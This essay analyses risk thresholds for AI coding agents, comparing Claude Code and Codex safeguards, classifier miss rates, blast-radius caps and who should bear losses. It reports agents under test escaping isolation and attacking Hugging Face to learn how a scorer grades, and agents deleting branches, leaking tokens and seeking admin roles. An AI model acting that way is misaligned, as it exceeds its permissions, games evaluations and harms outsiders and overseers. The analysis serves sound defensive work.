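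*Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the British ruling that questioned the gross disproportion test, gave more weight to accepted standards. Workers in the knitting industry had suffered hearing damage from noise of 85 to 90 decibels, and a 1972 government code of practice treated 90 as the limit. The Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that ordinary employers who followed the code had not broken their duty during most of the period in question. However, it applied a long-standing principle that an employer can't rely on a common practice once common sense or new knowledge shows that it is clearly bad.

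The European Commission had earlier challenged British law as too lenient. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), it argued that limiting an employer's duty to what is reasonably practicable breached a European directive on safety at work. The Court of Justice dismissed the claim in 2007 because the Commission hadn't proved that the directive required more.

None of these cases involved software or lost data, and they came from different legal systems, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would rule on an agent. But the knitting companies were following an official code, which is a much stronger defence than pointing to what other companies do. A company that ran an agent in bypass mode on a laptop full of customer records would have no such code to rely on. It would also have to explain why it ignored the toolmaker's written advice to use that mode only in an isolated environment.

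## What happens to the comparison when a rare event could be catastrophic?

Employers who compare agents with packages, or decide which safeguards to buy, mostly use expected losses. One very large loss can outweigh thousands of small ones in that average, yet a developer might use an agent for a whole career without seeing a loss that large. Analysts call the risk of rare, very large losses tail risk. Nobody has measured it well for agents or for packages, and a small change in the guess can change which one looks riskier.

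### A comparison that flips

All the figures in this example are invented except the miss rate. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its August study, so we assume it misses 11%. Over a year, one developer's agent submits 50,000 actions for checking, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The classifier therefore checks 5 dangerous actions and misses an average of 0.55. Most missed actions do little damage, but one in 1,000 causes a catastrophe, such as a leak of every customer record the company holds.

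| Type of harmful action | Share | Cost each | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90% | $200 | $99 |
| Serious | 9.9% | $5,000 | $272 |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $2,000,000 | $1,100 |
| All | 100% | $2,675 on average | $1,471 |

Packages carry a 2% yearly chance of a compromise that costs $100,000, an expected loss of $2,000. The agent looks about a quarter safer, but that depends on a guess that catastrophes make up 0.1% of harmful actions. Catastrophes account for three quarters of the agent's expected loss. If their share were 0.3%, with the extra 0.2 percentage points taken from the serious class, the agent's expected loss would be about $3,666 and packages would look much safer. The two risks are equal when the share is just under 0.15%.

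A developer couldn't tell from experience which of these cases applied. At 0.1%, they would have a catastrophe about once in 1,800 years, and at 0.3% about once in 600. Either way, they would probably see only years with no harm and years with a $200 mistake. If they averaged only the minor and serious losses, they would estimate the agent's yearly cost at about $371, less than a fifth of the figure for packages.

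The share of catastrophes also depends on what the agent can access. Anthropic's log of agent misbehaviour includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third that tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Each of these actions could do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on the backups and on who else could read the token.

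The example assumes that the classifier misses the same proportion of minor and catastrophic actions, which may be wrong. Anthropic measured the 11% on commands that were clearly dangerous. Catastrophes will make up a smaller share of what gets through if the classifier catches the worst commands more reliably than the rest, and a larger share if the worst commands tend to look routine.

### How long a clean record has to be

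Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has never gone badly wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula known as the rule of three, which it credits to Hanley. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the probability of seeing no catastrophe in n harmful actions, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the actions are independent and each has a probability p of being a catastrophe. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To rule out a probability of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, an employer would need to observe about 3,000 harmful actions without a catastrophe. At 0.55 harmful actions per developer per year, that takes about 5,450 developer-years, or about 55 years for a company with 100 developers. The company would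 replace the model and the classifier many times before then.

Even an agent that is safer than packages would probably fail such a test. To establish that the agent's expected loss is below $2,000, the employer has to show that fewer than about 0.15% of its harmful actions are catastrophic, which takes roughly 2,000 harmful actions without a catastrophe. If the true share is 0.1%, 2,000 harmful actions would include two catastrophes on average, and the chance of seeing none is only about 13%.

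An agent maker with a million active users would accumulate 5,450 developer-years in two days, but those users may have moved to a newer model before anyone discovers a leak from those two days.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire when someone bases a decision on it, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose an employer has seen 300 harmful actions from a new agent, none catastrophic. The upper limit is 1%, which gives an expected loss of about $11,350 a year. An older agent with 3,000 harmful actions, also none catastrophic, gets a limit of 0.1% and an expected loss of $1,471. The employer would keep the older agent only because it has had more time to do harm. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same objection to using the rule for comparisons,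 and adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism.

The employer can instead start from an estimate that uses everything it knows, such as how many customer records the agent can read and how often it has made small mistakes near them, and then update that estimate with experience. Two sensible people could still start from 0.1% and 0.3%, and several years of their own data would hardly bring their estimates closer together.

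### Plotting losses by size

An average also hides which sizes of loss each risk produces. Safety engineers show this with an F-N curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N. HSE used such curves to develop its criteria for accidents that could kill many people at once. The same method works with money in place of deaths. In the worked example, with the original 0.1% share, it gives:

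| Loss of at least | Agent | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | once in 1.8 years | once in 50 years |
| $5,000 | once in 18 years | once in 50 years |
| $100,000 | once in 1,800 years | once in 50 years |
| $2,000,000 | once in 1,800 years | never |

The agent causes losses of at least $200, and of at least $5,000, more often than packages do. Packages cause losses of at least $100,000 far more often than the agent does, but only the agent can cause a loss of $2 million. An employer that could survive a $100,000 loss but not a $2 million one might reasonably prefer packages, even though the agent's average loss is lower.

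Some regulators go further and draw a limit line that the curve should stay below. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the usual form:

frequency of accidents killing N or more ≤ C ÷ N^α

C sets how often an accident may kill at least one person, and α sets how steeply the limit falls for larger accidents. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare if α = 1 and a hundred times as rare if α = 2, which reflects an aversion to disasters. The Netherlands uses C = 1/1,000 and α = 2 for major industrial sites, so an accident that kills 10 or more people should happen at a given site no more than once in 100,000 years. Engineers have developed other limits for dams in the United States and Canada and for chemical risks in Hong Kong and Britain.

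*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) proved that judging risks by limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. A limit line for agents could have the same problem, although it would be easy to write down and would explicitly address rare catastrophic events.

The verdicts can be unreasonable because a line tests only the worst point on a curve. If the limit is 1/N a year, a plant whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people, at a frequency of 0.0011 a year, breaks the limit, although it kills an average of 1.1 people a year. A plant that stays just under the line for every size of accident up to 1,000 deaths meets the limit but kills an average of about 7 people a year.

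The inconsistency appears when someone assesses two systems together. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a simple example. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once in 10 years, and another has an accident that kills 100 people once in 100 years. Each exactly meets a limit under which accidents that kill at least N people may happen 1/N times a year. The limit for the two together is 2/N, so accidents that kill at least 10 people may happen 0.2 times a year. They actually happen 0.11 times a year, so the pair seems to be well below its limit even though each system is exactly at its own.

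If both accidents became 50% more frequent, each system would exceed its own limit, but the two combined would still pass, at 0.165 against a limit of 0.2. A company with a fixed line for agents could likewise reject two teams when it assesses them separately and approve them when it assesses them as one department, even though neither team had changed.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead, which means the average harm, with extra weight on large accidents if people think they deserve it. That rule is consistent, but it relies on the average again, which depends on the unknown share of catastrophes. The objection applies less to the Dutch use of the line than to a strict rule because, according to TU Delft, the Dutch line is a reference, and the authorities have to justify their decision about a site whether or not it crosses the line.

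### One cause, many machines

The rule of three and the loss table both treat harmful actions as independent. But agents share models, classifiers and reading material, so one fault can affect many machines at once. Anthropic's August switch to auto mode covered four subscription plans, and Garner Health, a healthcare company, applied auto mode to all 550 of its employees through a central setting. A flaw in the classifier would have exposed all of these users. A planted instruction on a popular web page could reach every agent that reads the page.

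Sharing a classifier makes the outcome more extreme even when the average stays the same. Suppose 1,000 agents receive an instruction to run the same harmful command. If each machine had its own reviewer with an independent 11% chance of missing the command, about 110 machines would be damaged almost every time. Copies of one classifier may all reach the same decision. In that case, there is an 89% chance that no machine is damaged and an 11% chance that all 1,000 are.

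A shared cause can also make a good record almost useless as evidence. At the catastrophe rate from the worked example, 10,000 developers would together have 5.5 catastrophes and lose $11 million a year. If the catastrophes are independent, the developers will soon notice them. If they come only from a shared fault that hits 1,000 machines at a time, the long-run average is still $11 million a year, but the losses come from one $2 billion event roughly every 180 years. A decade then has about a 95% chance of passing without a catastrophe. After such a decade, someone who applied the rule of three to its 55,000 harmful actions would conclude that catastrophes make up less than 0.006% of them, when the true long-run share is 18 times as high.

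Package worms such as ChainDrop have the same property, so packages also have a tail of rare, catastrophic losses. The worked example favored packages by assuming that every compromise costs $100,000. If one compromise in 50 cost $5 million instead, the expected loss from packages would rise from $2,000 to $3,960, and the agent would look safer again even with catastrophes at 0.3%. An estimate that includes a tail for agents has to include one for packages too, and there is no data to determine the size of either.

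Central control can help end a disaster as well as spread it. A registry can remove a malicious package, as npm did with Axios, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty update from everyone at once if somebody notices the fault. Neither step recovers data that has already left a machine.

### Agents that attacked an outside company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part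 in the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade the exercises. Some joined in after recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

None of this happened on a user's machine. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and told them to exploit software, in some cases through exercises that were impossible to complete. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The incident therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a coding agent on a laptop would attack anyone. The investigators also relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and their data was missing a small part of the activity.

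It is still good evidence that agents can harm an organisation that never chose to run them, so losses can extend beyond the developer, the employer and the employer's customers. It is also good evidence that agents can go wrong together because they influence one another, as well as because they share a model. More than 50 had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. A loss table built from past reports of deleted files and leaked keys would not have included an event like this.

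### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the tails of some probability distributions are so uncertain that they can dominate any cost-benefit calculation. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) defines a fat-tailed distribution as one in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcomes get worse.

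His central point is that limited data can produce a fat tail even when the real process has a thin one. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If an analyst knows its spread exactly, a loss more than five standard deviations above the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the spread from ten observations, they should use a Student's t distribution for the next loss, and the chance becomes about 1 in 3,700. The chance is higher only because the true spread might be larger than those ten observations suggest. More data lowers the chance, but the extreme tail stays fat with any finite amount.

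Weitzman combined this with an assumption about how badly people want to avoid ruin. As a disaster gets worse, its probability falls, but the value of having a little more to live on rises faster. The expected value of a little extra future consumption then has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. Assuming a minimum below which consumption can't fall makes the expected value finite, but it then depends heavily on the level of that minimum, which nobody knows.

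William Nordhaus, another economist, accepts that tails can matter a great deal but thinks the theorem applies to few real problems. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if it is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He objects that, under the kind of preferences Weitzman assumes, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of impact. He also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, they would make no difference to what anyone should do.

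Corey Dethier argues that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities people should consider when making decisions. To test how much that choice matters in a given case, Nordhaus suggests including rarer and rarer events and checking whether the answer settles. He calls it weak tail dominance if the answer settles but still depends strongly on the tail of rare events, and strong tail dominance if it never settles.

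If the worked example included further classes of catastrophe, each ten times as rare as the one before, the agent's expected loss could level off or grow without limit. If each class also costs five times as much as the one before, the new classes add $550 a year, then $275, and so on, and the total levels off at about $2,570. If each costs ten times as much, every new class adds another $1,100 and the total keeps growing.

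Nordhaus's view seems closer to the truth for an agent on one company's machines, since the agent can't leak more records than it can reach. But the comparison with packages still fails, because even a finite total of $2,570 reverses the conclusion that the agent was safer.

### Limiting the loss

Weitzman allows one exception to his theorem, "strong a priori knowledge that restrains the extent of total damages". Climate policy may have no such limit, but an employer can create one. It can give the agent credentials that open only a few systems, keep backups where the agent can't delete them, put a spending limit on the cloud account, and let the agent work on a small extract of the customer database. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these measures reduce the worst loss from $2 million to $50,000.

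| Share of harmful actions in the worst class | Expected loss, no cap | Expected loss, capped at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,471 | $399 |
| 0.3% | $3,666 | $448 |
| 1% | $11,347 | $622 |

Without the cap, the employer has to know whether the share of harmful actions that are catastrophic is above or below 0.15%. With the cap, the agent stays below the $2,000 figure for packages unless that share exceeds about 6.6%, a rate high enough that a company could notice it in its own records. The employer still has to judge probabilities to decide whether the cap is worth its price. If the cap costs $500 a year, it pays for itself when more than about one in 2,100 harmful actions is catastrophic, and it is worth more the more the employer has underestimated the risk of catastrophe.

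A cap can fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI meant to isolate attacked Hugging Face. If the cap in the example failed in one out of every 20 catastrophes, the expected loss at a 0.3% share would be about $609 instead of $448, still far below the uncapped figure. This assumes that the cap fails at random. If an agent is looking for a way around its limits, it may be most likely to cause a catastrophe when it succeeds, and the cap could then reduce the expected loss by much less.

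Some apparent caps only move the loss to someone else. A company with $500,000 can't pay for a $2 million catastrophe. At a 0.3% share, its own expected loss from the agent is about $1,190, so to the company the agent looks safer than packages. The full expected loss is $3,666, and customers and creditors bear the difference. To limit the harm itself, an employer has to restrict what the agent can reach.

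A limit on each machine also does not control a failure shared by many machines. If one faulty update caused a $50,000 loss on each of 10,000 machines, the total would be $500 million. Limiting that total requires limiting how many machines one change can reach before anyone checks the results, for example by releasing a new model or classifier to 1% of users first. A staged release works well for faults that show up quickly, such as deleted files, but poorly for stolen keys or for an attacker who waits until the release is complete.

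For a few systems, even a small chance of failure may be too much. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. An employer could treat the only copy of a hospital's records this way and give the agent no access to it.

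## Who should set the threshold, and in what form?

An employer who gives an agent no access to a hospital's only records has set a threshold without estimating any probability. Most thresholds need more information than that. The four main forms differ in what someone must know to use them, and in how they fail:

| Form | Example | What someone must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | At most one serious loss per 1,000 developer-years | How often losses of each size happen | Nobody can measure the risk well enough to enforce the limit |
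| Benchmark | No riskier than unvetted packages | Two risks, in the same unit | The benchmark moves, or was too high from the start |
| Limits by class of action | No deletions outside the project without a person's approval | Which class an action belongs to | One class includes both trivial and disastrous actions |
| Cap on blast radius | The agent works on a machine that holds no live credentials | Everything the agent can reach | The boundary has a gap, or the work needs something beyond it |

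### A number to plan with

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared risk thresholds, which directly define how much risk from the most capable AI models is too much, with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model too risky. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. So they recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mostly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

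An employer could likewise use both a number and classes of action. Suppose it will tolerate one serious loss per 1,000 developer-years, and each developer's agent submits 50,000 actions a year for review. Then, on average, at most one action in 50 million can cause a serious loss. By the rule of three, showing that the agent meets this limit would take about 150 million actions without a serious loss. The employer can use the limit to decide which kinds of action need a person's approval, though a reviewer can't apply it to a single command.

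OpenAI's first reviewer for Codex gave each action a risk score and approved it only if the score was below 80, according to *Add guardian approval MVP*, the record of the code change that introduced the reviewer. A score of 79 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of harm unless someone has compared past scores with outcomes. *Agent approvals & security*, in the Codex documentation, describes risk classes instead. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions, allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them and no rule forbids them, and allows low-risk and medium-risk ones when the policy permits. Users can understand these classes more easily than a score, though a model still has to judge which class an action belongs in.

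Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic benchmarked it against an average user. That comparison can help a company choose between two ways of supervising an agent, but it doesn't determine how a classifier should handle a particular command, so Claude Code also uses classes.

### The rules in Claude Code and Codex

The two products have similar rules once automatic review is on:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
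|---|---|---|
| The reviewer always refuses | Sending code or secrets outside the organisation | Critical-risk actions |
| The user can authorise | Destructive actions such as overwriting shared history | High-risk actions |
| No review | Read-only actions and most edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| After repeated refusals | Goes back to prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
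| If the reviewer gives no verdict | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |

The rule in the first row limits only what the classifier may approve. Anthropic says that a user who wants to send data outside can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

For the second row, Anthropic requires the user to name the target as well as the action. Telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't authorise it to overwrite a shared branch, because the user hasn't named the branch. Each approval normally covers one action. A user can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push", and the classifier will then block it. But Claude Code sometimes condenses a long conversation to save space, which can remove the instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

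Codex's recommended and default settings partly reflect whether a user could undo any damage. The recommended setup lets the agent edit files only in folders under version control, where an earlier copy should exist, and starts it in read-only mode elsewhere. By default, Codex also stops the agent from changing the project's git folder, which holds the history a developer would use to reverse a bad edit.

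Codex and Claude Code limit repeated refusals differently. In Codex, an agent could have 9 of every 50 requests refused and continue indefinitely, as long as the reviewer never refused three in a row. Claude Code would stop that agent at its twentieth refusal. However, Claude Code's session total also counts false alarms, so at the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's March test, a session would reach 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions.

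Going back to the user also requires a user to be there. In an unattended run with no way to answer prompts, Claude Code blocks the action but lets the agent keep working and look for another route, even after it has passed the limit. A stricter employer could end such a run and have someone read the log before restarting it.

Anthropic describes an earlier prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. At that rate, a developer whose agent submitted 100,000 actions a year would receive about 40 Slack requests every working day, which is a lot for someone who already ignores prompts. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out.

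Some engineers also classify actions by who they would affect. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Zhou switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. These limits are sensible because a developer can't take back an email, unlike a draft, once a colleague has read it.

Classes work poorly when an action's consequences depend on information the classifier doesn't have. For example, Claude Code lets an agent push ordinary changes to a project's main branch. Those changes might wait a week for testing at one company and go live in minutes at another. An employer whose changes go live that quickly can add a rule that requires a prompt before every push.

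### Judging a command by its effects

Wu and colleagues built their reviewer, Caper, to address this problem. They give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a standard pair of commands that follow instructions in a file called a Makefile. In one project, those instructions delete only the build folder, but in another they delete the source code and the project's history. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

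Caper works in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container where the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records file changes, attempted connections and any reading of passwords or keys. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically under 1 kilobyte, which includes the changes to small text files.
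4. A model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which a user asked the agent to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

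| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, predicting the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode again ran with other companies' models, so the comparison between the last three rows is more informative. A model that predicted the effects prevented at least as much harm as Caper did, but it also blocked most of the harmless commands. Observing the effects mainly helped the reviewer avoid refusing safe work.

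The reviewer also needs to act before the changes become permanent. Another system in the study, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and left the agent to undo any mistakes. Harm still occurred in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. On the broader set of 682 tasks, YoloFS did no better than having no reviewer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to leaked credentials, because a leak can't be undone.

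On those 682 tasks, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. It also reduced the share that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often declined the task or stopped to ask the user. Reviews took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as reviews without the report. For an employer, the main drawback of the extra safety would therefore be more unfinished tasks.

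Caper can't help much with live services. Restoring a snapshot doesn't retrieve an email or repair a remote database, so Caper has to keep the network off. It then can't observe what the command would do to the real service. A program could also detect the container and delay its harmful actions until later. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who had adapted to Caper. The quality of the model matters too. When Wu and colleagues substituted a weaker one, harm was slightly more common with the report (33.3%) than without it (25.5%).

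For work inside a project, though, this approach makes limits by class much easier to apply. An employer that forbids an agent from deleting files older than the current session could check a list of what the command deleted, instead of guessing from the command's wording.

### Capping what the agent can reach

Setting a cap on blast radius requires the least information about how often an agent goes wrong, but somebody has to know exactly what the agent can access. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics* describes one way to control that access. The blog's author admits that running Claude Code in bypass mode on a personal computer is "a terrible idea", but does it anyway. For agents at work, the author's company starts a new virtual machine for each session and discards it afterwards, so it doesn't matter if the agent destroys the machine.

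The company also keeps its keys away from the agent, which has only placeholders. A separate program replaces these with real credentials when a request that meets certain conditions leaves the machine. A hijacked agent therefore can't steal a key, but it could still misuse one, for example by sending a harmful request to a permitted service. The conditions therefore have to be written as carefully as any other rules. The author sells this service and has a reason to favour it, but the design follows the usual advice to keep valuable things away from programs that might misbehave.

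Caps can also have gaps that their users don't know about. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), the Codex sandbox on Linux and Windows used to allow access to some locations when it couldn't determine whether its rules permitted it. Version 0.150.0 blocks access in those cases. Before that release, an employer could have written the correct limit and still been wrong about what the agent could reach. The best way to check a limit is to have the agent try the forbidden action on a disposable file before relying on the limit to protect important data.

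### Who decides, and who bears the loss?

The form of a threshold matters less if the wrong person sets it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5, by what an agent may do without permission and what people still approve. At level 3, a person approves individual commands or risky steps, and a flaw can affect the developer's machine, a build server or a connected service. At level 4, the person approves only the finished result, and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone checks it. At level 5, people approve only the policies that govern the agent and any exceptions. At the higher levels, a flaw can harm more outsiders, and the people in charge review fewer of the actions that could harm those outsiders.

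The vendor decides for many users because it chooses the default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except where the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which Anthropic said would give their administrators time to review the change. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

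It makes sense to give a large company more review time than a hobbyist, but a customer's plan is a poor guide to whose data is at risk. A freelancer on an individual plan may hold the customer records of several small businesses, none of which were given time to review anything.

One exception depends more on the kind of data involved. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, still start in manual mode, though they can switch to auto mode or bypass mode. The exception leaves the decision with the employer, which has legal duties to patients, but doesn't obviously make patients safer. Anthropic's August study suggests that people who approve commands by hand catch fewer dangerous ones than auto mode does.

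Vendors have the best evidence about how agents behave, since they can study far more sessions than any customer. They also benefit when people use agents more. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Developers benefit from this too, but a vendor that gains from longer sessions and suffers little of the harm from a leak may accept more risk than the people whose data leaks would.

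A vendor can also remove a setting that an employer relies on. Codex had an approval policy called "untrusted" that prompted the user before every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI retired it on 20 August, and its replacement prompts only when the agent tries to go beyond the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* explains that teams who wanted the extra checks now have to write their own rules. Sessions that used the old setting stopped with an error instead of continuing with fewer checks, so these teams would have noticed the change.

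An employer can overrule its developers if it puts its rules in the right settings. Claude Code lets companies tell the classifier which actions to block, but Anthropic warns that a developer's personal exception can override some of these rules. Only the company's strictest settings, such as deny rules that apply before the classifier runs, are beyond a developer's control. If an employer put "never change the payments database" among the weaker rules, a developer could override it. In Codex, the employer's policy takes precedence over the developer's. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company allows its own staff only the two sandboxed modes, so nobody can choose full access, and requires approval for unfamiliar web addresses.

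The developer makes the decisions that no policy anticipated. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who checks every action when he works on live systems, said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is a good attitude for an engineer, but the person responsible for a loss may not be the one who bears it. If an agent leaks a payroll file, the developer might lose a job, but the people in the file have their bank details and salaries exposed.

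### Why a developer's consent doesn't bind customers

Consent can justify a risk only to the person who gives it, or to someone who has authorised them to decide. A developer can't give up a customer's interest in keeping a medical record private, because that interest belongs to the customer. This is true even if the vendor warned the employer, the employer trained the developer, and each of them consented properly, because the customer still hasn't consented.

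Current products don't make this distinction clearly. Under Anthropic's rules, an agent can put a customer's email address in a proposed code change only if the developer has named that detail and said who will receive it. This is a useful protection against carelessness, but the classifier checks for the developer's consent even though the email address belongs to the customer.

Customers' agreement to an employer's terms of service doesn't mean they accepted any level of risk from any tool the company later adopts, particularly if it never told them about the tool. The terms may well permit the company to store their records and use outside software to process them. People outside the company agreed to even less. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it.

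A better objection is that companies can't ask every customer about every tool. They don't ask before installing a package or changing cloud providers, and a rule that required every customer's consent would stop nearly all software development. This seems right, so something other than consent, such as legal liability or a limit set by a representative, has to protect third parties.

Liability would help by making the employer count losses it can otherwise ignore. Suppose that turning off review saves an employer $1,000 a year per developer but adds $300 to its own expected losses and $1,500 to its customers' (invented figures). The employer gains $700, but the employer and customers together lose $800. If the employer had to compensate customers in full, it would keep the review. But compensation can't make a medical record private again, and customers may never find out which company leaked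 their data.

A regulator could set a minimum standard that employers may tighten but not relax. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to ultimately define risk thresholds. But a regulator would know less than the vendors about how often agents cause harm. It could begin with limits that don't depend on that rate, such as requiring separate credentials for any agent that can reach personal records, and require companies to keep the data needed to set better limits later.

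By the same reasoning, developers can set the limit for files whose loss would affect only them, and an employer can set it for losses it would bear itself. When the loss would fall on customers or strangers, neither should be able to loosen the limit merely because the developer finds it inconvenient.

### The records a threshold needs

An employer that says its agents stay within a threshold should be able to show this to others. It first needs a log of what the agents did. Codex can export a record of each approval decision, including whether a user or a setting made it, and of each action's result. OpenAI leaves this export off by default, so an employer has to turn it on before something goes wrong to have a record of it.

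Codex also leaves out the text of users' requests unless the employer includes it, because requests can contain source code and sensitive data. Without the request, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the user authorised an action. One compromise would be to keep the text only for refused actions and actions that touched live systems, and to limit who can read it.

Claude Code lists the actions its classifier has refused and can pass each one to a company's own logging program. A company can't learn much about risk from refusals alone, so someone also has to check a sample of the actions the classifier allowed. A purely random sample won't help much, because if a person checked 300 allowed actions and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%, or 500 harmful actions a year for an agent that submits 50,000. It would be better to concentrate on actions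 outside the project, which are fewer and can do more damage.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. Claude Code's classifier blocks changes to session transcripts by default, but an employer who wants firmer evidence could copy each entry to a server the agent can't reach.

The second requirement is a count of harms by severity. Anthropic's scale from its study of flagged sessions could serve as a starting point. A 0 is a change that the user can fully reverse on their own machine, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. An employer should also record who bore each loss, because exposing one patient's records might look minor on a scale built around harm to companies but could be very serious for the patient.

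The record should also include near misses. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions. For each near miss, the employer could note what would have happened without the block and whether any other safeguard would have prevented it. If the classifier was often the only safeguard, the employer is relying heavily on a classifier known to miss some dangerous commands.

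Finally, every threshold needs a review date and a person responsible for the review. Between 8 July and 20 August 2026, npm stopped running install scripts by default, Anthropic changed Claude Code's starting mode and OpenAI retired an approval policy. An employer that reviewed its rules once a year could have relied for months on a threshold based on settings that no longer existed. A new model, a new set of credentials or a serious near miss should therefore prompt an earlier review.

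A review can also loosen a limit. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that people should aim to be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees, and suggested that this might be possible as soon as late 2026. An employer considering those permissions could first check its own log to see how many of the agent's refused requests would have done serious damage if the reviewer had approved them.
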